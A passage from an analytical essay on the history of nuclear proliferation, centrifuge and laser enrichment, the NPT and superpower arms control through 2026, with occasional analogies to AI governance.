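Fissile material was the slow and expensive part of a first bomb for the Soviet Union and China. The gas centrifuge made highly enriched uranium much cheaper and easier to produce in secret. The danger threshold T stayed the same, but many more countries could now afford to reach it. Most countries that set out to build their own centrifuges did far better than Libya, which bought centrifuges but never enriched any uranium with them.

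### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges, but the machines of the 1940s kept breaking down. General Groves instead chose gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more certain to work. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) compares the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge with a centrifuge plant that a country could have built by the 1960s. Kemp teaches nuclear engineering at MIT and once advised the State Department on nonproliferation. The figures below come from a passage of his article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

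| | Oak Ridge diffusion plant | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 44 acres under one roof | would fit in a high-school cafeteria |
| Electricity | nearly three times as much as Detroit | one diesel generator |
| Staff | about 12,000 at the wartime peak | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |

Kemp thought the small plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014, whereas Oak Ridge and Hanford took most of the Manhattan Project's budget. Part of the difference is scale, because Oak Ridge went on to supply a large arsenal. The small plant could enrich only enough uranium for one bomb a year, but that is plenty for a country with none.

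A fairer comparison is with the plutonium plants that Livermore priced for the Nth Country Experiment, at about $60 million in the 1960s. American consumer prices rose roughly sevenfold between then and 2014, so Kemp's centrifuge plant would cost about a twentieth as much in real terms. (The two estimates may not assume the same output.)

American officials foresaw this. In 1957 Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, told them about a machine far simpler than anything under development in the United States or Germany. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2012) show that the Atomic Energy Commission then had a contractor, Union Carbide, study whether other countries could build a secret centrifuge plant. The company reported in 1960 that a small plant "would not be too difficult". Union Carbide then developed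 centrifuges itself, and a team of at most 15 people had a group of them working together within 15 months.

Union Carbide also estimated how many years different kinds of country would need, and revised its figures in 1964.

| Type of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, without knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
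| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The second study was less alarming than the first, but it still concluded that even the least developed countries could produce highly enriched uranium within a decade. It estimated that knowledge of American work would save two or three years, slightly more than most historians think espionage saved the Soviet Union.

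The commission's staff wanted to classify centrifuge research and put safeguards on exports. This was difficult because the German and Dutch programmes were openly commercial, and one official thought 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop the technology. The staff also recognised that classification could only slow the spread of the latest advances. Even without those advances, a simple centrifuge was enough to make material for a bomb.

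### Kemp's study of national programmes

Half a century later, Kemp examined whether controls on technology had kept countries from developing centrifuges. He studied the history of the national programmes and the engineering requirements of the machine, drawing on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, he and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

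He found that technology was a barrier at first, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now "within reach of nearly all states", without foreign help or any materials that exporters could withhold. The machine's requirements stayed the same while ordinary engineering and manufacturing improved. A country could therefore reach the threshold just by industrialising, even if it fell further behind the best centrifuge makers.

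Accounts of the study give different totals. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries and the MIT interview to 21 programmes, which would agree if one country had two programmes. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the twenty succeeded without outside help and that several of the others could have done so. The two counts probably measure different things, since a team's size doesn't determine whether it has foreign advisers. On either measure, about two-thirds of the countries succeeded without much of what export controls are meant to deny them.

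Kemp told MIT News that there was now "really no way to stop countries" that want centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme. He wants governments to do more to address the reasons states seek nuclear weapons, by reducing the threats they face and making the bomb a source of shame rather than status. He would still keep some export controls, because they slow the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

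The historical evidence doesn't quite support a claim about "nearly all states". Countries that chose to develop centrifuges were probably more capable than those that never tried, so their two-thirds success rate is weak evidence about the rest. For the rest, Kemp has to rely on his analysis of what the machine requires and on the old government studies. According to the 1964 study, non-industrial countries could not do it alone. Many of those countries have since industrialised, as Kemp points out, but some have not.

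### Why later bomb projects did worse

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, finds that later bomb projects were slower and less successful than early ones, the opposite of what we would expect if building a bomb had become easier. He counts seventeen projects in which a country's top leaders clearly committed to producing a bomb.

| Projects launched | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
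|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Hymans argues that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor a lack of money explains why the later projects failed. The treaty took effect in 1970, but its inspections were weak until the early 1990s. Both inspectors and Western intelligence agencies missed Iraq's huge programme until the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium, and the countries that failed were richer on average when they started than those that succeeded.

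Hymans's own explanation is management. Nuclear scientists work well when they control their own work, but political leaders in many developing countries can easily interfere. Saddam Hussein's scientists were enthusiastic after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but years of distrustful and domineering treatment wore them down. China built its bomb while poor and in turmoil, which Hymans credits to Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise ahead of political loyalty and described himself as a servant of the experts. Nie finished in 1964, three years early. If he had only kept to schedule, Mao's Cultural Revolution would have begun before the bomb was ready, and Hymans thinks China might have had to wait more than a decade.

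Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at it. But he expects such problems to stop only a small subset of future proliferators, while Hymans expects them to delay or defeat most.

Hymans's figures can't settle the matter, because he counts whole bomb projects, while Kemp studied one way of making the material. Of today's nine nuclear states, only Pakistan relied on centrifuges for its first weapons. Also, by 1970 most of the well-run industrial countries either had the bomb or had decided against it, so the later failures of Libya and Iraq are weak evidence of how long Sweden or Japan would take. They do suggest that in recent decades the governments keenest to have the bomb have often been bad at building it, though policy can't rely on that continuing.

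Montgomery (2025), in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, makes a related argument about technology that countries obtain from others. He divides its spread into four stages: a country gains access to the technology, puts it to use, fits it into its existing programme, and faces other countries' responses. A programme can stall at any stage. For example, tacit knowledge does not come with the blueprints, and a machine designed for one country's factories may not suit another's.

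Montgomery's main example is A. Q. Khan's network, which should have been an ideal way to spread centrifuges. Khan took a design from URENCO that the company had already abandoned, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue this one. Citing Kemp's own estimates, Montgomery writes that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simple machine themselves took two years on average. Khan's customers inherited the design's problems, and because they all used similar parts, intelligence agencies could trace their orders. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation.

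That goes too far. Montgomery shows that buying a difficult design on the black market was a mistake, but the two-year average supports Kemp. A patient government that built a simple centrifuge with its own engineers would have finished sooner than Pakistan did and placed fewer suspicious orders abroad. North Korea came closer to doing this than Iran or Libya did. It chose a better Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

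### Delay and detection

Even controls that can't stop a determined country may be worth having. Jenkins points out that they force it to develop the technology itself and to spend time finding and fixing its own mistakes. Other governments can use that time to persuade the country to give up its programme, as happened with Libya. The delay also gives them longer to discover the programme.

How likely they are to do so is in dispute. Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult to detect because the plant is small and uses little power. Montgomery replies that centrifuges still give off heat and that countries still have to buy special materials. Heat probably helped analysts find Kangson, a suspected North Korean enrichment site. Montgomery expects new technology to help both sides and to have little net effect. Manufacturers might 3D-print centrifuge parts, for example,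 but the printed centrifuges would give off just as much heat.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, doubt that proliferators and those trying to detect them will stay evenly matched. They argue that AI could replace some of the tacit knowledge that earlier programmes lacked, and that AI companies will keep improving their models for commercial reasons, whatever the effect on proliferation. Detection depends on governments and international agencies, which tend to upgrade their methods only after a crisis, as when the IAEA gained stronger inspection powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

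Their model of this race gives the hiding side a score P(t) and the detecting side a score D(t). In 2025, P is 20 and D is 50. Concealment then improves along an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, because even perfect designs would leave a country needing materials and factories:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is in years and g sets the speed of improvement. Detection rises in steps. The chance of catching a secret programme is high while D is well above P, about even when they are level, and never less than 10 per cent. States start secret weapons programmes at an average rate of λ = 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. If q(t) is the chance of detection, the expected number of undetected programmes in ten years is

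R = ∫ λ × (1 − q(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10,

and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

Allison and Herzog consider three speeds of improvement. The slowest resembles the spread of 3D printing, and the fastest matches how fast some AI capabilities were doubling when they wrote. For each speed, they compare two modest upgrades to detection, in years 3 and 7, with three large ones, in years 1, 3 and 6. The crossing times in the table follow from their equations, though they calculate only the first in the paper.

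| Doubling time for concealment | Concealment overtakes detection, modest upgrades | Concealment overtakes detection, large early upgrades | R, modest upgrades | R, large early upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | year 6.3 | year 10.3 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| 25 months | year 4.4 | year 7.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | year 1.1 | year 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

In the slowest case, large early upgrades delay the point at which concealment overtakes detection by four years, to about ten years and four months. The model stops after ten years, so the upgrades seem to remove the risk. Governments would have to use the four extra years for further upgrades or other measures. In the fastest case, the delay is only about four months.

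R can't exceed 0.45 in any of these cases, because states start only half a programme per decade on average and inspectors always catch at least a tenth of them. The value of 0.40 therefore means detection has almost completely failed. Allison and Herzog also consider what would happen if more states started programmes because they expected to avoid detection. With modest upgrades, R in the fastest case then rises from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected programme. Large early upgrades reduce R only to 0.90.

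These results depend heavily on assumptions. Concealment can reach 120, but detection reaches only 82 even with the large upgrades, so concealment is bound to win if improvement is fast enough. Nobody has measured either score, and doubling an AI model's performance at science or programming does not make a building twice as hard to find. The paper presents its model as a heuristic, not a prediction. It is most useful for separating two questions: whether a country can make a bomb, which takes a fixed amount of capability, and whether it can finish unnoticed, which depends on its advantage over the inspectors. Detection can therefore keep a cheap technology out of use for a while if the detectors keep improving.

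### Laser enrichment in 2026

Laser enrichment may eventually replace centrifuges, as centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion, but for decades it looked unpromising. Acton (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, recounts that the United States abandoned its laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. The company in charge dropped an Australian alternative called SILEX in 2003 because it seemed too expensive to commercialise. General Electric bought the rights in 2006, but its joint venture with Hitachi decided to withdraw from it in 2016.

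The project survived under its operating company, Global Laser Enrichment. CSIS's *SILEX* reports that the company announced a successful large-scale demonstration in September 2025, making SILEX a nearly commercial technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then licensed the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, as World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported on 1 December. The review took 16 months, two months less than planned (NRC, 2026). The plant will recover usable uranium from waste left by earlier enrichment. The company has yet to make a final investment decision, and *The US Finally Has a New Uranium Enrichment Plant on the Way* (Lee, 2026) gives 2030 as the planned start of operations.

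The Paducah plant is meant to enrich uranium to at most 8 per cent, far below weapon grade, so the main worry is what other countries might do if it succeeds. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* explains that a laser plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant and perhaps cheaper. Hospitals, factories and laboratories buy specialised lasers, which makes suspicious orders harder to spot. In a 2016 article reported by Space War, the physicist Ryan Snyder warned that ordinary laser research could give more countries a latent weapons capability. He saw General Electric's withdrawal as a second chance to consider the risks.

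NTI adds that laser enrichment requires highly specialised skills and that many states would struggle to get powerful enough lasers. If Kemp is right, a country seeking its first bomb would have little reason to try lasers when a simple centrifuge would do. Lasers would matter most to a country that could master either technology and cared more about secrecy than cost.

The commercial case for new plants also makes it harder to restrain other countries. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, accuse the Trump administration of contradicting itself by insisting on zero enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of enrichment technology elsewhere. In 2016, Acton judged that the controls on dual-use nuclear technology were "remarkably successful to date" but under growing stress, and that the prospects for strengthening them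 were bleak.

### Kennedy's forecast and the countries that stopped short

At its broadest, Kennedy's 1963 warning was that 15 to 25 states could have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, describes the secret study behind it in Asterisk. A month before the warning, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow as the cost fell by a factor of two to five.

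Of the eight countries McNamara named, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. India tested a device the next year, and South Africa later built six warheads. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which he did not name, also built nuclear weapons. His forecast about cost was reasonable, and may have been too cautious about enrichment. But he wrongly assumed that countries would build the bomb once they could afford it.

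Estimates of how many countries could build a bomb vary widely, mostly because analysts define nuclear latency differently. Allison and Herzog count about ten technologically advanced states that have the full range of fuel-making knowledge but no weapons. Robichaud refers to two dozen countries that keep some degree of latency as a hedge. Hymans cites a common claim that more than forty could build a bomb within a few years, but he doubts it because it ignores management. Kemp's figure of "nearly all states" is broader still because it includes countries that would have to start from nothing and covers only enrichment. Each of these groups is at least as large as the group of nuclear-armed states.

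If n countries can build a bomb and each has a probability p of starting a secret programme in a given year, the expected number of new programmes is n × p a year. Allison and Herzog's rate of 0.05 comes from ten countries at 0.5% each. They check it against the two secret programmes, Iran's and Syria's, that they count as having begun after 1991 and gone beyond basic research. Two in 34 years is about 0.06 a year, or one attempt per state every 400 years if spread over Robichaud's two dozen latent states. Falling costs have raised n, but p has been so low that the number of nuclear states has hardly changed.

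Robichaud offers this record as a hopeful precedent for AI, because it shows that a powerful technology need not spread just because it can. The record gives less reason for hope if individuals can cause a catastrophe, because there are far more of them than governments. Two dozen governments with a low p make few attempts, but if a million people had the capability and only one in a million tried in a given year, there would be one attempt a year on average. Individuals also have no alliances or export industries to lose, and the risk of losing these has been among the main reasons governments have held back.

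Robichaud gives most weight to the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, alongside alliances, international controls, and the threat of sanctions or military force. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up the idea of a bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Kemp adds that most states value their economic and political ties more than a weapon they don't urgently need.

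Italy fits the alliance explanation well. According to Kemp, it developed centrifuge technology independently, but it never built a bomb. As a NATO member, it already had American protection, which building a bomb would have put at risk.

Sweden is harder to explain in this way because it belonged to no alliance during the Cold War. It was one of the first countries to consider nuclear weapons seriously, and Union Carbide put it in the group that could produce highly enriched uranium soonest. Montgomery groups it with Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany, which in his account never got beyond exploration because they lacked a clear reason to continue. That seems plausible, but he admits that motivation is difficult to study. It is too easy to infer that a country without a bomb had no motive to build one.

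Norms raise a similar problem, since a country that has no use for nuclear weapons gives up little by condemning them. Hymans has some evidence that the norm affects what states do. The Indian test of 1974, the exposure of Israel's arsenal in 1986, the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean tests from 2006 did not lead many more states to seek the bomb. By 2013, fewer states were engaged in suspicious nuclear activities than ever before. He thinks governments abstain out of self-interest as well as principle, because such destructive and indiscriminate weapons are useless for almost all military purposes.

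Sanctions probably work best when the threat of them is enough to keep a country from seeking nuclear weapons. Robichaud calls their record mixed in hard cases but thinks the prospect of sanctions has deterred other countries. South Africa, one of the hard cases, built its weapons despite growing international isolation.

South Africa is also the clearest evidence that motive matters, because it dismantled its six warheads in 1989, when its scientists knew as much about making them as they ever had. President F. W. de Klerk later explained that the country's security had improved, citing among other things the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. The motive to have nuclear weapons can also return. Kemp warned in 2014 that the situation in Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, could lead other states to rethink the weapons' value.

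## Separate treaties for nuclear leaders and newcomers

Governments pursued arms control and nonproliferation through separate treaties. The arms control treaties limited the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) relative to each other, while the nonproliferation rules barred nearly every other country from having nuclear weapons. If the superpowers had signed only the treaties with each other, they would have capped the two largest arsenals but left countries such as Sweden and Libya without any rules, which would have been a nuclear version of the frontier-only assumption.

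### What the superpowers' treaties counted

The main agreements came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the later negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and strategic arms reductions (START).

| Agreement | Signed | Main limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972 | 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet long-range missile launchers | Expired in 1977 |
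| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | Two defensive sites each, later one, with up to 100 interceptors per site | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
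| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | In force from 2011 to 2026 |

Each of these limits made sense only in relation to the limit on the other country. The United States accepted fewer launchers in SALT I because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads, and the agreement limited neither. Congress disliked the unequal totals, so later treaties set equal ceilings.

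The treaties left each country able to threaten the other. In the earlier formula N × s × p, s is the share of weapons that survive a first strike and p is the share that get through defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept p high for both sides by restricting defences. START I protected s by halving the number of the heaviest Soviet missiles, which particularly threatened American missiles on the ground. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the reasoning behind New START's caps was that both countries already had enough weapons to threaten each other and could meet their security needs within the limits. At those limits, each could still deploy about 26 times as many warheads as North Korea has in total.

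The treaties also left out a great deal. New START's ceiling came to less than half of either country's present military stockpile, because it excluded warheads in storage and short-range weapons. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the aircraft could carry. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, but the treaty let them remove and keep the warheads. None of the treaties in the table limited fissile material, which a newcomer needs more than anything else.

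### A fixed date and a fixed quantity

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. China exploded its first device a little over two years before the cutoff. India exploded its first more than seven years after it, so India cannot become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however advanced its weapons are.

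Moving the date would be nearly impossible, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state make them. The other parties promise not to make or acquire them. Their promise covers any "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", with no minimum yield and no distinction between fission and thermonuclear weapons, so it rules out a crude 1945 bomb as well as a modern missile warhead.

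Non-nuclear parties must also accept safeguards, meaning that IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. To judge how much missing material matters, inspectors use the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The uranium figures have not changed since 1980, although the leading arsenals have changed a great deal. The Soviet Union's 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949 was small compared with the American total, but it would have been more than two significant quantities.

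The significant quantity sets how much diverted material inspections should be able to detect and how often inspectors must visit. It does not limit what a country may own. Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, about 5,550 significant quantities, are lawful because inspectors can account for them. Critics who want to change the figure mostly want it lower. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same. The agency is short of money, so its members find any change politically difficult. The right number depends on what a bomb requires, not on how good the best bombs are. Supporters of some AI rules, by contrast, expect the thresholds to rise with the frontier.

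The inspection system takes some account of what a country can do. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes an older set of criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995 and based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Since the early 2000s the agency has also drawn up plans for individual states, based partly on their technical capability. Inspectors may therefore look harder at a country with an enrichment plant, but the prohibition is the same everywhere. One gap is that a non-nuclear state can take material out of safeguards to fuel a naval reactor if it promises not to use the material in weapons.

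### Export controls

The NPT also requires its parties to put safeguards on the nuclear material and specialised equipment that they sell to non-nuclear states. A group of suppliers called the Zangger Committee began meeting in 1971 to agree on which equipment this covered. India's 1974 nuclear test showed that safeguards on some exports were too weak. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the reactor used heavy water from the United States.

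The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member enforces them through its own export laws. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's programme, the group added controls on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The controls cover equipment that would help a country build its first bomb, even if the leading nuclear states would consider that equipment obsolete.

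*International Security*'s summary of *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapon when suppliers act as a cartel, and that cartels are harder to maintain when great powers compete. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's treatment of India supports the second claim. In 2008 its members agreed to an American proposal to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which had tested weapons and had never joined the NPT. The United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, in part to balance China. So suppliers can relax the rules on newcomers when a leading state stands to gain, even if the technical lists don't change.

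### Why the superpowers wanted both

The superpowers hoped their treaties with each other would save money, make the other side's forces more predictable and reduce the temptation to strike first. None of this reduced the danger from additional nuclear states. A new arsenal could restrict what a superpower did abroad, as Kroenig's research suggests, or draw it into a war that an ally had started.

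In the 1950s the superpowers themselves dropped their earlier secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with allies such as France and China (Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, 2019). Soon afterwards they worked together to create the IAEA, so that recipients would accept safeguards.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman compare the superpowers to a cartel. In their theory, widespread nonproliferation requires the superpowers to join in coercing the states that resist, which they can do only if most other states comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which had disrupted their alliances. The Soviet quarrel with China is one likely example.

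The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against a nuclear newcomer in August 1977, even while competing for influence in southern Africa. The Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and Western governments pressured South Africa into calling off the test. South Africa still went on to build six nuclear weapons.

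### The bargain with non-nuclear states

Coercion would not have been enough to bring 191 parties into the NPT. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, non-nuclear states kept what Article IV calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties agreed to share equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. This is the treaty's only formal link between barring newcomers from nuclear weapons and limiting the leaders' arsenals.

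The NPT's provisions for peaceful nuclear energy allow many states to become capable of making a bomb, even though the treaty bars them from having one. A country can lawfully build an enrichment plant under safeguards, which shortens its breakout time. It can then withdraw from the treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Non-nuclear states also benefit from each other's restraint. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as a large number of prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals. Each rival does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Verdier argues that superpowers can resolve these dilemmas with a mix of threats and bribes.

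A small model shows where inspections come in. Let both rivals score 0 if neither has the bomb. A state gains g if it alone gets one and loses v if only its rival does, and each loses c if both do, where v is larger than c. Now let k be the price of arming, which includes sanctions and the loss of foreign aid. If the rival stays unarmed, a state will also stay unarmed as long as

k > g.

If the rival arms, the state will hold back only if

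k > v − c.

For a frightened country, v − c may be far larger than g. No practical threat or bribe would keep such a country unarmed next to a nuclear rival, but a moderate one would be enough if the country were confident that its rival had no bomb. Inspections can provide that confidence. They would help the inspected country as well as its neighbours, even if the superpowers never gave up any weapons.

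### Could either system have worked alone?

The two systems have different histories, which allows a rough test. When the NPT opened for signature, no treaty limited the number of American or Soviet weapons. The two governments announced that day that they would hold talks on strategic arms, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks, and the first limits came in 1972.

The two countries later had no legally binding limits on their long-range missiles and bombers between 1977, when SALT I's limits expired, and 1994, when START I took effect. *After New START* (2026) overlooks this gap when it dates the last period without binding limits on their strategic forces to the early 1970s. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still restricted defences during the gap, but the ceilings on offensive weapons were only political promises, which the United States abandoned in 1986. The world's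 nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads around the same time. The NPT kept gaining members throughout, so it can evidently survive for many years without binding limits on the leaders' offensive weapons, at least while members still expect negotiations to make progress.

Arms control would probably have achieved less without nonproliferation. Even a few small arsenals complicated the superpowers' talks. In 1967 the United States justified its first planned missile defence system mainly by the threat from China, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for British and French weapons to be taken into account. If 20 countries had built the bomb, the superpowers would have had to allow for many more arsenals.

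A simple calculation shows the problem. Let a, r and c now stand for the number of American, Russian and Chinese weapons. Suppose the United States wants at least as many as the other two combined, so a ≥ r + c, while Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, so r ≥ a. Together these give

r ≥ r + c,

which is possible only if China has none. Nobody's official position is quite this simple, but relative targets can conflict in a way that a target of zero can't. Any number of countries can stay at zero at once.

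The treaties for nuclear leaders and newcomers were most directly linked after the Soviet Union broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. The first three promised in 1992 to join the NPT as non-nuclear states, and Russia would not bring START I, which dealt with the leaders' relative numbers, into force until Ukraine had done so. Ukraine joined on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect the same day.

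### Did the NPT depend on mutual vulnerability?

One argument is that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. While a superpower still hoped for a decisive advantage, it might have welcomed nuclear-armed allies. Once neither could escape retaliation, an ally's bombs added little to either superpower's security and gave one more government the power to start a war.

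The timing fits fairly well. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States in 1962 and several hundred by 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature. The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan fits too. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of nuclear energy and offered to give up its weapons once that control was in place. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections and a ban on its own bomb while the American monopoly lasted.

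But the superpowers cooperated on nonproliferation before they were equally vulnerable. The IAEA dates from 1957, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. One of the main obstacles in the mid-1960s was an American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews that included West Germans. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed this. Negotiations progressed after the United States dropped the plan, which supports Coe and Vaynman's emphasis on alliances.

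Mutual vulnerability probably made the NPT easier to agree on, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary, because there has been only one such treaty and too much changed in the 1960s to isolate one cause. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports a weaker claim, that a rival with a serious bomb programme won't agree to forgo nuclear weapons while the leader keeps its own. The 1968 NPT did not require the Soviet Union to give up its weapons, since it recognised the country as a nuclear-weapon state.

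### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. Trump called the offer a good idea, but his government never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Each side's restraint now depends on what it believes about the other, which it can no longer check through the treaty's inspections.

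The American government wants a new agreement that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and deals with China's growing stockpile. China says the two largest nuclear powers must make cuts first. Both positions have merit. China's 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American stockpile, but the gap is closing, and a treaty with Russia alone would not address that.

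Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing proliferation, but gave no timetable and announced no talks on reducing their own arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that no negotiations had begun by December. Even without limits on their own arsenals, the three could still agree that other countries should not get the bomb, though a promise to talk commits them to little.

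### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the final obstacle as a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members.

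The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over arms control and nuclear testing, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists references that negotiators cut or weakened, including those to a successor to New START, no-first-use pledges, and pauses in producing fissile material for weapons. The draft also lost a reference to North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The superpowers' old cooperation now seems more reliable for protecting their own arsenals than for acting against a newcomer.

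An attempt to save the proposals for a stronger review process also failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The next conference is due in 2031.

The treaty's obligations do not depend on its review conferences, which had failed before, including in 1980, 1990 and 2005. But three failures in a row are new, and Viet called a third failure disastrous for the treaty. This was also the first review conference held with no limits on the American and Russian arsenals and no talks under way. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that an arms race among the three largest powers would weaken nonproliferation. The record from 1977 to 1994 suggests that this weakening would take time, but the superpowers were negotiating in most of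 those years.

### Is the system unfair?

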